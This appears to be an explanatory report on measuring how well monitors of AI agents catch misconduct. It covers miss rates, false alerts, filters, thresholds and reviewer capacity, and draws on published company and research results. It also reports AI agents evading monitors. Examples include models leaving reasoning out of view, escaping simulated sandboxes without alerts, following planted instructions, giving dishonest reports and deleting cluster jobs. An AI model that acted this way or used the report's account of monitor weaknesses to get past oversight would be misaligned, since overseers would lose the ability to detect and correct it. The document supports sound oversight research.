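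Test cases can vary in difficulty even when the tasks are the same. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI formerly used in production and measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases. They also warn that constructed transcripts can contain artefacts that reveal them as tests, such as an agent's remarks about a "side task" that appears nowhere in its instructions. A monitor that relies on such remarks would not have them to detect in a real case.

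A monitor's average accuracy on a mixed test set depends on how many easy cases the set contains. Separate rates for each kind of behaviour, and for blatant and subtle versions of it, are more informative. It would also help to include harmless transcripts that look bad, such as one in which an agent deletes files because its user asked it to.

### Verification bias: cases that nobody checked

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the follow-up that establishes the truth. If only people with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, doctors will confirm many of the cancers the scan detected and few of those it missed, so the scan will appear more sensitive than it is.

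By default, a monitoring programme mostly checks the transcripts its monitor flags, because reviewers read alerts. Suppose a month's transcripts contain 100 cases of some behaviour and the monitor flags 50 of them. Staff read every alert and a random 2% of the unflagged transcripts, and find 50 cases among the alerts and one in the sample. The monitor flagged 50 of the 51 cases they found, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%, when it is actually 50%. Staff can correct for this by counting the one sampled case as about 50, since they read one in 50 of the unflagged transcripts. If they had read no unflagged transcripts, they could not make this correction.

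The bias can also enter through a company's collection of past incidents. If the company found most of those incidents through the monitor's own alerts, running the monitor on them again mainly tests whether it is consistent. If the company records how it discovered each incident, it can leave the ones the monitor found out of the test.

### Anthropic's results from April 2026

The *Alignment Risk Update* has the most detailed public results for a company's internal monitors. The table gives the share of each test set that Anthropic's two offline monitors flagged. Both can see the agent's reasoning. SHADE-Arena, Minimal-LinuxBench and MonitorBench are sets of constructed tests from research on catching sabotage by AI agents.

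| Material | Monitor that reads the agent's output | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 | not reported |
| SHADE-Arena | 96% | 94% to 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench (69 transcripts) | not reported | 93% |
| MonitorBench, hard version | not reported | 87% |
| Synthetic examples | 72% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts showing reckless or risky behaviour | not reported | 5 of 7 |
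| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% | 1% |

The 72% can't be compared directly with the 96% above it, because the synthetic examples were single responses, while the SHADE-Arena figure is for whole conversations, in which the monitor has many chances to raise a flag. If those chances were independent, a monitor that catches 72% of suspicious responses would catch 98% of conversations containing three of them. They probably aren't, since a monitor that misses some kind of reasoning once is likely to miss it again. A company should therefore test sensitivity on the same unit that it sends to reviewers.

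For the monitor that also reads the prompt, the rate falls from 100% on synthetic transcripts to 5 of 7 on real ones. One would expect this drop from spectrum bias, but seven cases are too few to establish it, because the 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%. Verification bias is less of a concern here because, as Anthropic notes, staff often learned of the real cases by routes other than the monitor. The perfect score on the models trained to misbehave is also weak evidence, because with three cases the interval starts at 29%, and nobody had explicitly trained these models to hide what they were doing.

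In its SHADE-Arena tests, Anthropic checked for artefacts by removing direct discussion of the harmful side goal from the agents' reasoning and running the monitor again. The monitor flagged 97% of the conversations, so it had apparently not been relying on agents stating their plans.

The more sensitive version of the prompt-reading monitor also flagged more ordinary traffic. An earlier version, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, caught 70% of the Minimal-LinuxBench transcripts and flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic. The version that reasons before it decides caught 93% of the transcripts but flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, which meant about three times as many alerts.

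Anthropic concludes that sensitivity is probably high for most of the risks that a misaligned coding agent poses, but could be very low against an agent that knew enough about the monitor. The test sets are poor evidence of sensitivity against such an agent, so a company has to argue separately that its agents are unlikely to know that much.

The share of traffic flagged has since fallen. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite newer Anthropic figures of one to two flagged transcripts per thousand, roughly a tenth of the April rates. The monitors may have become better at recognising harmless work, or they may have become less sensitive. Anthropic may also have changed which traffic it covers or how it counts a transcript. Readers can't tell from the flagged share alone which of these explains the fall, so it's best to publish it with a sensitivity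 measured at the same time.

### How little five planted transcripts prove

A good monitor is of little use if the filter applied to its alerts discards the real cases. Anthropic's filter for the prompt-reading monitor discards 95% of its alerts. To check whether real cases get through, staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and the filter let four through.

Four out of five is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the pass rate p at which a filter would have only a 2.5% chance of passing four or more of the five:

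5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.284

The upper end is the pass rate at which the chance of passing four or fewer is 2.5%, so 1 − p⁵ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.995.

In the invented week, the monitor flags nine of the ten cases and the filter passes 80% of those, so about seven reach the people who read the alerts. If the only evidence about the filter were that it had passed four of five real cases, the expected number could be anywhere from 2.6 to 9.0. The filter would be worth having even at the bottom of that range, where it passes 28% of the real cases the monitor flags. It passes only about 5% of alerts overall, so a real case would still be more than five times as likely to get through as a typical alert.

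More planted transcripts would narrow the interval, though rather slowly.

| Planted | Passed | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

A company that wanted 95% confidence in a pass rate above 90% would have to plant at least 29 transcripts and see every one get through the filter. This seems practical because constructed transcripts cost little to make, and a test of the filter alone takes no reviewer's time, since the company can remove the planted transcripts before anyone reads them.

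These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the planted transcripts are a random sample of the cases that matter, which isn't true of five transcripts that people wrote for a single exercise. They also apply only to the filter as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic regularly updates its filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity, and it had not run a similar test on the filter behind its other monitor.

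A filter can lose cases that the monitor has found. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter prioritises the most dangerous behaviour, although the company would have liked to see these incidents too. In effect, the monitor and the filter used different case definitions, and a test using only dangerous transcripts would not have revealed this.

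The pipeline as a whole found several of the most important dangerous actions that the model took during its internal deployment, as well as several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It can therefore catch real misconduct, but calculating its sensitivity would require knowing how many cases it missed.

### What the companies publish

GovAI concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not made enough public for outsiders to judge how well offline monitoring works. It knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject. It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those transcripts get through the full pipeline to a person. The test with five planted transcripts partly answers this criticism, since it covers one filter, but it is too small to change the conclusion.

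OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of high sensitivity if employees catch only the obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 cases, 20 blatant and 80 subtle. Employees report ten of the blatant ones, and the monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and eight of the subtle ones. The monitor has caught everything that employees reported, but its true sensitivity is 28%.

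Testing the monitor on cases that employees report would probably overstate its accuracy, because whatever makes misconduct obvious to an engineer (an error message, a missing file, an odd remark by the agent) is usually in the transcript for the monitor to read as well. Even if ten reported cases were a random sample, a monitor that caught all ten could still miss up to about a quarter of cases overall. A reported case that the monitor had missed would be more informative, since it would reveal a kind of case that the monitor can't yet handle.

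GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of synthetic attack transcripts the pipeline sends to human review;
- report what fraction of those transcripts the reviewers then escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack;
- make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

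Under the recommendations on human review and escalation, a company would report figures for the whole pipeline instead of one for the monitor alone. It could produce them fairly easily by planting more transcripts. Making the transcripts realistic is much harder, because nobody has a good sample of real attacks to compare them with. Griffin and colleagues say that arguing convincingly that test transcripts are a fair proxy for dangerous behaviour in deployment is an open problem. In the meantime, outside evaluators could help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that they check directly whether a company's monitoring covers enough of its agents' activity, identifies harmful behaviour accurately and leads to suitable review.

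### A new agent needs a new test

A monitor's sensitivity depends on the agent as much as on the monitor, so it can change as agents change. By contrast, an X-ray machine that works well this year will probably work about as well next year, because tumours don't change much. Anthropic found that its newer offline monitors would have missed one of its 2026 incidents because they accepted the agent's reasoning, though they caught the others.

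AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep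 this up over tens of thousands of words. Anthropic's output-reading monitor scored its 96% on SHADE-Arena using only the agents' reasoning, so results like this may soon be out of date.

The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested scored 32%, so the rate hasn't risen steadily. An attempt that the monitor overlooks still counts as a failure if the agent lacks the skill to escape, so these figures aren't quite miss rates, and some of the increase over earlier models may come from more capable agents rather than a less effective monitor. The version of Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. It refused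 to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out. Counting those, about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape.

Companies should therefore measure sensitivity again for each new agent, using transcripts from that agent. Rerunning the old test set is also worthwhile, because it shows whether a change in the result comes from the monitor or from the agent. The weekly alert count cannot replace either test, because it barely changes when sensitivity falls. If a new agent reduced the monitor's sensitivity in the invented week from 90% to 70%, it would flag seven real cases instead of nine, and the total would fall from about 10,009 alerts to 10,007.

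## Work out how many alerts will be false

In the invented week, about one alert in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor flags 90% of real cases and only 1% of harmless transcripts. Many people would guess from those rates that most of the alerts are real. This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a positive result by the quality of the test and overlook how rare the condition is.

### From prevalence to PPV

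Bayes' rule gives the probability that a transcript contains the target behaviour once the monitor has flagged it:

P(case | alert) = P(alert | case) × P(case) / P(alert)

The bar means "given". So P(case | alert) is the PPV, P(alert | case) is the sensitivity, and P(case) is the prevalence. P(alert) is the flagged share, and substituting the earlier formula for it gives:

**PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)**

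In the invented week, the numerator is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009. False alerts add 0.99999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, to the denominator, so the PPV is about 0.09%. Counting transcripts gives the same answer and shows the effect of the filter.

| Stage | Real cases | Harmless transcripts | Share that are real | Harmless per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% | about 100,000 |
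| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | about 1,100 |
| Passed by the filter | 7.2 | about 500 | 1.4% | about 69 |

Each stage divides the last column by a fixed factor, called its likelihood ratio, whatever the prevalence. The monitor's ratio is 90, because it is 90 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless transcript. The filter's ratio is 16, or 80% divided by 5%. Multiplied together, they give 1,440, so passing both stages is strong evidence of a real case, but that week there are 100,000 harmless transcripts for every real case. The filter still leaves 507 alerts, ten times as many as the reviewers have time to read.

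### How low the false-positive rate would have to be

Suppose the company wants one alert in ten to be real, and has no filter. The monitor finds nine cases, so it can raise only 81 false alerts. That is a false-positive rate of 81/999,990, or about 0.008%, which is one harmless transcript in 12,000. The monitor would have to cut its false alerts by a factor of more than 100 without missing any more cases.

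The filter makes the target easier to meet. With 7.2 real cases getting through it, the target allows 65 false alerts after the filter, or about 1,300 before it. The monitor's own false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 0.13%.

Better sensitivity is no substitute for a lower false-positive rate. A monitor that caught all ten cases but still flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would have a PPV of 0.1%. When the behaviour is rare, PPV is roughly prevalence × sensitivity / false-positive rate, so halving the false-positive rate roughly doubles PPV.

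False positives also accumulate when a monitor makes many separate checks. Shaywitz (2026), in *The Other Side of Bayes*, recounts a warning that if a genetic panel contains 10,000 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, more than 60% of the people who take it will get at least one false positive. Similarly, if a monitor makes 100 independent checks on each transcript and raises an alert when any of them fires, each check would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to keep the overall rate at the 1% in the invented week. Long transcripts will therefore tend to produce more false alerts than short ones, unless the company adjusts for length.

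### Two fields that met the problem earlier

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) examined this problem in computer security. He considered a small office network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. The prevalence was therefore 2 in 100,000, twice that of the invented week. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond to them. He doubted that any detector could reach a rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half the intrusions.

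Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. This may not apply to AI agents, because each additional run gives an agent another chance to misbehave. The number of cases may therefore grow along with the number of transcripts. PPV would then stay about the same, but there would still be more false alerts.

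The second precedent is the polygraph test that US agencies gave their own staff to look for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees took the test and ten of them were spies.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
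| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

These figures assume an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee thought that real tests would do worse. The same hypothetical test would be quite useful in a criminal investigation where half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, because between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that prevalence affected the number of false alarms per spy far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold.

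The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. But it noted that doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to look for rare conditions, either because the test is much more accurate than a polygraph or because a more accurate test can follow a positive result. The polygraph had no such follow-up test. With a monitor, a reviewer can open a flagged transcript and often see what the agent did. A PPV of 1.4% is therefore less damaging for a monitor than for a polygraph, as long as there are enough reviewers to check the flags.

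### Detectors of hijacked agents

Tests of agent monitors often hide how many alerts will be false in real use, because attacks make up so much of the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

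The researchers then ran their own tests on hijacked agents, which have followed instructions an attacker planted in something they read, such as an email. One detector, a simple statistical model, used the tools an agent had called, along with features such as the number of steps and the length of the results. Its AUROC was 0.879. AUROC, the same measure as the polygraph's accuracy index, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking and doesn't depend on any threshold or on how common attacks are.

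Alerts depend on a threshold, which Abbasi and colleagues set so that the detector would flag 80% of the attacks in its training data. On new data, it flagged 77% of hijacked runs and 19% of the others. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. There would be about 250 false alerts for every true one at a prevalence of 0.1%, and about 25,000 at the prevalence of the invented week.

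The number of false alerts also depends on the kind of harmless run. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The figure of 12.2 false alerts per true one comes from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless runs were hard negatives. The ratio would be about 7.5 if none of them were hard negatives and about 25 if all of them were. A company whose agents do a lot of authorised security work has many hard negatives, so it should expect a lower PPV than one whose agents mostly write reports.

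Meta's monitor AlignmentCheck, which uses an AI model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, gave equally variable results. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in one collection of recorded agent runs and 31% in a synthetic collection. At 2% prevalence, its PPV would be 32% on the first and 5% on the second.

One detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alerts on the synthetic collection, but did no better than chance on the recorded runs. It worked by weighing the words in a transcript, and it had learned quirks of how the synthetic collection was made. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs and only 5% of the hijacked ones.

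*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests the harder task of predicting misconduct from an agent's earlier, innocent-looking steps. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the misconduct and has a PPV of at least 70% when 8% of transcripts are bad. None of the seven models in its main comparison met both criteria. All of GPT-5.4's alerts were correct, but it missed 31% of the misconduct. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its PPV was 35%.

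The 8% is a stand-in taken from the share of chatbot users' requests that are malicious, and it is probably far too high for serious misconduct by agents. At 8%, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 44%. At 1 in 100,000, the same monitor would raise about 11,000 false alerts for every true one. Even a monitor that raises no false alerts on a benchmark of 1,000 harmless transcripts could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alerts in the invented week.

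### A second test must make different mistakes

A filter can raise the PPV only if it rejects harmless transcripts that the monitor has flagged. In the invented week, the filter passes 5% of them. A company can't assume this figure just because the filter flags 5% of ordinary harmless transcripts. The monitor's false alerts are the harmless transcripts that one AI model rated most suspicious, and another model will probably rate many of them as suspicious too.

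Even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes matters a lot. Suppose a filter flags 5% of all harmless transcripts and the monitor flags 1%. If ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, the share of the monitor's false alerts that the filter passes is:

0.05 + ρ × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 0.05 + 2.17ρ

With no correlation, the filter passes 5% of the false alerts, which leaves 500. With a correlation of 0.1, it passes 27%, which leaves about 2,700. If it still passes 80% of the real cases, the PPV falls from 1.4% to about 0.3%. At a correlation of 0.44, it passes every false alert. The company should therefore measure the filter's pass rate on the monitor's own false alerts, because that rate already reflects any correlation.

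AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the filter from a different developer may therefore help less than expected.

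Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied an arrangement much like a monitor and a filter. A cheap classifier graded pieces of writing against a list of criteria, and a language model took over when the classifier was unsure. On the classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. More expensive models repeated the errors too. The combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight. Grading essays and chatbot replies is a different task from reading agent transcripts, so the exact figures may not apply to monitors.

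A company also can't find shared errors just by checking whether its monitors agree, because judges that share a consistent error don't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

The most promising filter is probably one that uses different information from the first test. Shaywitz gives an example from prostate cancer screening, where a high level of a protein called PSA usually leads to an MRI scan and perhaps a biopsy. In an analysis of a Swedish trial, adding a second blood test that combined several related proteins with clinical information would have avoided 41% of the scans and 28% of the biopsies, but delayed the detection of 4% of the significant cancers. By contrast, measuring how fast PSA was changing added little.

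Running the same monitor again, like repeating a PSA test, removes some random errors but not systematic ones. If a monitor has flagged an agent for deleting a database, a filter could check whether the user had asked for the deletion, or whether the same job runs every night. The filter should also reach its verdict without seeing the monitor's verdict. The National Research Council warned that polygraph examiners who saw earlier examiners' conclusions would agree more often but probably be less accurate.

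All of this applies to serial testing, in which a transcript reaches a person only if both monitors flag it. In parallel testing, a flag from either monitor is enough. Parallel testing can catch cases that one monitor misses, which serial testing cannot, but it adds false alerts. Two monitors with independent errors and false-positive rates of 1% each would together flag about 2% of harmless transcripts.

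### Raising the threshold

The company could also raise the score at which the monitor issues an alert. How many more cases the monitor would then miss depends on how the scores are distributed. The National Research Council assumed in its calculations that the scores of guilty and innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, the monitor in the invented week would perform as follows.

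| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 62% | 6.2 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 0.003% | 35% | 3.5 | 32 | 10% |

The company can reach a PPV of 10% this way, but it would then miss more than half of the cases that the monitor used to find. The 0.008% calculated earlier assumed that sensitivity would stay at 90%, which would require a better monitor. The third row leaves as many false alerts as the filter does, but it keeps only 6.2 cases, while the filter keeps 7.2. The filter is therefore the better choice here, provided that it passes only 5% of the false alerts.

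This monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.995, far above the 0.90 assumed for the polygraph, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful PPV. The lower rows are the least certain, because they depend on the few harmless transcripts with the most extreme scores, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out. A monitor may also have no suitable setting. One that gives scores from 1 to 10, for example, may give even the top score too often.

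A threshold also needs checking when agents get new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools in their detector's training data, the detector's false-positive rate at the same threshold rose from 19% to 66%.

Another danger of a strict threshold is that people may treat the absence of an alert as clearance. The National Research Council found that officials in several agencies believed that passing a polygraph cleared an employee of suspicion, even though the agencies seemed to set thresholds at which most spies would pass. In the invented week, the absence of an alert raises the chance that a transcript is harmless only from 99.999% to 99.9999%.

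### Watching only high-risk agents

Watching fewer agents reduces the number of false alerts, but it raises the PPV only if the watched agents misbehave more often than the rest. A US commission on FBI security recommended polygraphs only for the staff who could do the most damage, and claimed this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council replied that testing fewer people would reduce the total number of false positives, but each positive result would be just as likely to be false.

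The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose the company monitors only the 100,000 weekly transcripts from agents with access to sensitive systems. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alerts. If the ten cases are spread evenly over all the transcripts, one of them will be in this group, so the PPV will still be 0.09% and the other nine cases will go unmonitored. If eight of the ten cases are in this group, the monitor will find 7.2 of them, the PPV will rise to 0.7%, and two cases will go unmonitored.

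It may still be sensible to start with the agents that have the most access, because their misconduct could do the most harm. But the company shouldn't expect their alerts to have a higher PPV.

A compromise is to watch every agent but use a stricter threshold for the less dangerous ones. If eight of the ten cases are in the sensitive group, the company could keep the original threshold for that group and apply the strictest one in the table above to the other 900,000 transcripts. The monitor would then find about 7.9 cases with about 1,030 false alerts, compared with nine cases and 10,000 false alerts with the original threshold for every agent. Passing these alerts through the filter would leave about six real cases and 50 false alerts, a PPV of around 11%. These figures are probably optimistic, since they assume that the filter rejects harmless transcripts just as easily when they have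 crossed the strictest threshold. The compromise also depends on the company knowing where most of the cases are, which it could learn only by looking at the other agents too.

### What two companies' counts can show

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Those four involved seven runs. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.3 million for each of those runs.

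Calling the rest false alerts would be misleading, because the first stage looked only for signs of internet access, not for misconduct. The search could use such a crude first stage because an agent needs an internet connection to break into an outside company's systems, and that connection usually leaves traces. This design would be harder to use for detecting dishonest reporting, which has no equally simple sign. How many transcripts people had to read depends on how many Claude flagged, which can't be worked out from the figures of 481 million, 9.2 million and four.

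The totals are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. The earlier search of 141,000 transcripts gave a rate of about 4 in 100,000, while seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search added hundreds of millions of transcripts of other kinds. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The wider search covered evaluations, training environments and similar internal records, so it gives no rate for customers' use of Claude.

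The absence of further severe incidents is only mildly reassuring, because finding all four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity as low as about 40%.

OpenAI continuously monitors its staff's coding agents and has published counts of runs and alerts. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation raised an alert at the highest level, which is meant for conduct such as coherent scheming.

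If "tens of millions" means between 10 million and 100 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for between one run in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Its false-positive rate at that severity can't have been much above 0.01%, even if all 1,000 alerts were false. This is close to the 0.008% that the invented week would require for a PPV of 10%, so such a low rate seems achievable in practice. But nobody can tell from the count how many cases the monitor missed to achieve it, and a monitor that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

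IT Brief UK reports that many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. These alerts may be correct, and they help to test the monitor, but including them would make the PPV look higher than it is in ordinary work. The count also excludes anything the monitor rated below moderate, so it would change if OpenAI redrew its severity levels.

The zero at the top level has the same weakness. If the monitor catches every scheming agent, zero alerts in 10 million runs would put the rate of scheming below about 3 in 10 million. If it catches only one in ten, the limit would be about 3 in a million. The company has said it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. To calculate a PPV for either company, outsiders would need to know how many alerts people reviewed and how many they confirmed, with alerts from deliberate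 tests counted separately.

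## Match the alerts to the people who review them

In the invented week, 507 alerts get past the filter and the reviewers have time for 50. If they chose at random, they would read about one alert in ten and open an average of about 0.7 real cases out of the week's ten. They would open no real cases in nearly half of such weeks.

A monitoring programme therefore has to meet a capacity condition:

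**alerts sent to reviewers per week ≤ reviews they can do well per week**

The condition includes the word "well" because a reviewer could close all 507 alerts by spending a few seconds on each. The company would meet the condition if its filter passed about 0.4% of the monitor's false alerts instead of 5%, while still passing 80% of the real ones. It could also hire ten times as many reviewers or raise the monitor's threshold. The table compares what 50 randomly chosen reviews would reach under different arrangements.

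| What goes to the reviewers | Alerts | Real cases among them | Real cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| Every alert from the monitor | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.045 |
| Alerts that pass the filter | 507 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| The same, with the monitor's false-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 56 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| No filter, with the monitor's false-positive rate cut to 0.003% | about 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
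| Alerts that pass a filter letting through 0.4% of false alerts | 50 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The two rows with a stricter threshold assume, as before, that the monitor's scores follow bell curves. In the fifth row, the monitor finds only 35% of the cases, but the reviewers see five times as many real cases as in the third row because they can read every alert they receive. A company that makes its monitor more sensitive without adding reviewers may find fewer cases.

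The economist Előd Takáts (2011) analysed a similar problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. Banks must report transactions that might be money laundering, and the authorities use the reports to decide what to investigate. If the fine for failing to report is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect. The authorities then receive more reports but less information, because a report no longer separates suspicious transactions from ordinary ones. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

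The team that runs a monitor may have the same incentive as the banks if it is blamed for missed incidents but doesn't pay for the reviewers' time. A fixed weekly allowance of alerts would work somewhat like Takáts's fee, since the team would have to decide which alerts were worth sending.

The allowance should be lower than the number of reviews available. If alerts arrive independently and average 50 a week, more than 50 will arrive in nearly half of all weeks. At an average of 40, this happens in about one week in twenty. Real alerts tend to arrive in bunches, such as when a broken tool makes many agents behave oddly on the same day, so a company probably needs more slack than that.

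Anthropic's researchers also do about fifty reviews a week, a figure the company gave in April 2026 and had not changed by August. For the prompt-reading monitor, an automated tool condenses the alerts into around 30 transcript summaries a week. Summaries save time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss anything it leaves out.

A review count that stays near 50 probably depends more on how much time the researchers have than on how often agents misbehave. Now that Anthropic monitors more of its agents' work, the researchers will review a smaller share of the alerts unless the company has also added reviewers or tightened its filters.

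### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Reviewers with enough time for every alert will still miss some real cases, and they will probably miss a larger share when real cases are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005, in laboratory experiments where people searched pictures for a target and said whether it was there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the target rarer, with no other change, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

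Experts at their normal work show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study that added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and the additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

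The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic. But people probably try harder when they think a real patient is involved, which would have pushed the result the other way.

In the invented week, 1.4% of the alerts that pass the filter are real, which is close to the prevalence in the clinic. If the reviewers had time for all 507 alerts but missed 30% of the real ones, they would find about five of the 7.2 cases. With the filter that passes only 0.4% of false alerts, 14% of the alerts would be real, so reviewers might have less to read and be less surprised by real cases. These figures are only a guide, because a command in a transcript is often more explicit than a faint mark on a mammogram.

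Each kind of misconduct will be rarer than misconduct in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees exaggerated progress reports every day could similarly miss the only data theft of the year.

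Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People required much more evidence before answering "present" (a standardised difference of 1.80), which also tends to reduce false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (0.13, with an interval that included zero). Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest shifts. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%.

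Inattention may also cause some misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If that is also true of people who read transcripts, shorter sessions might help more than telling them to be suspicious.

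The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on whether answers were correct, but this also increased false alarms.

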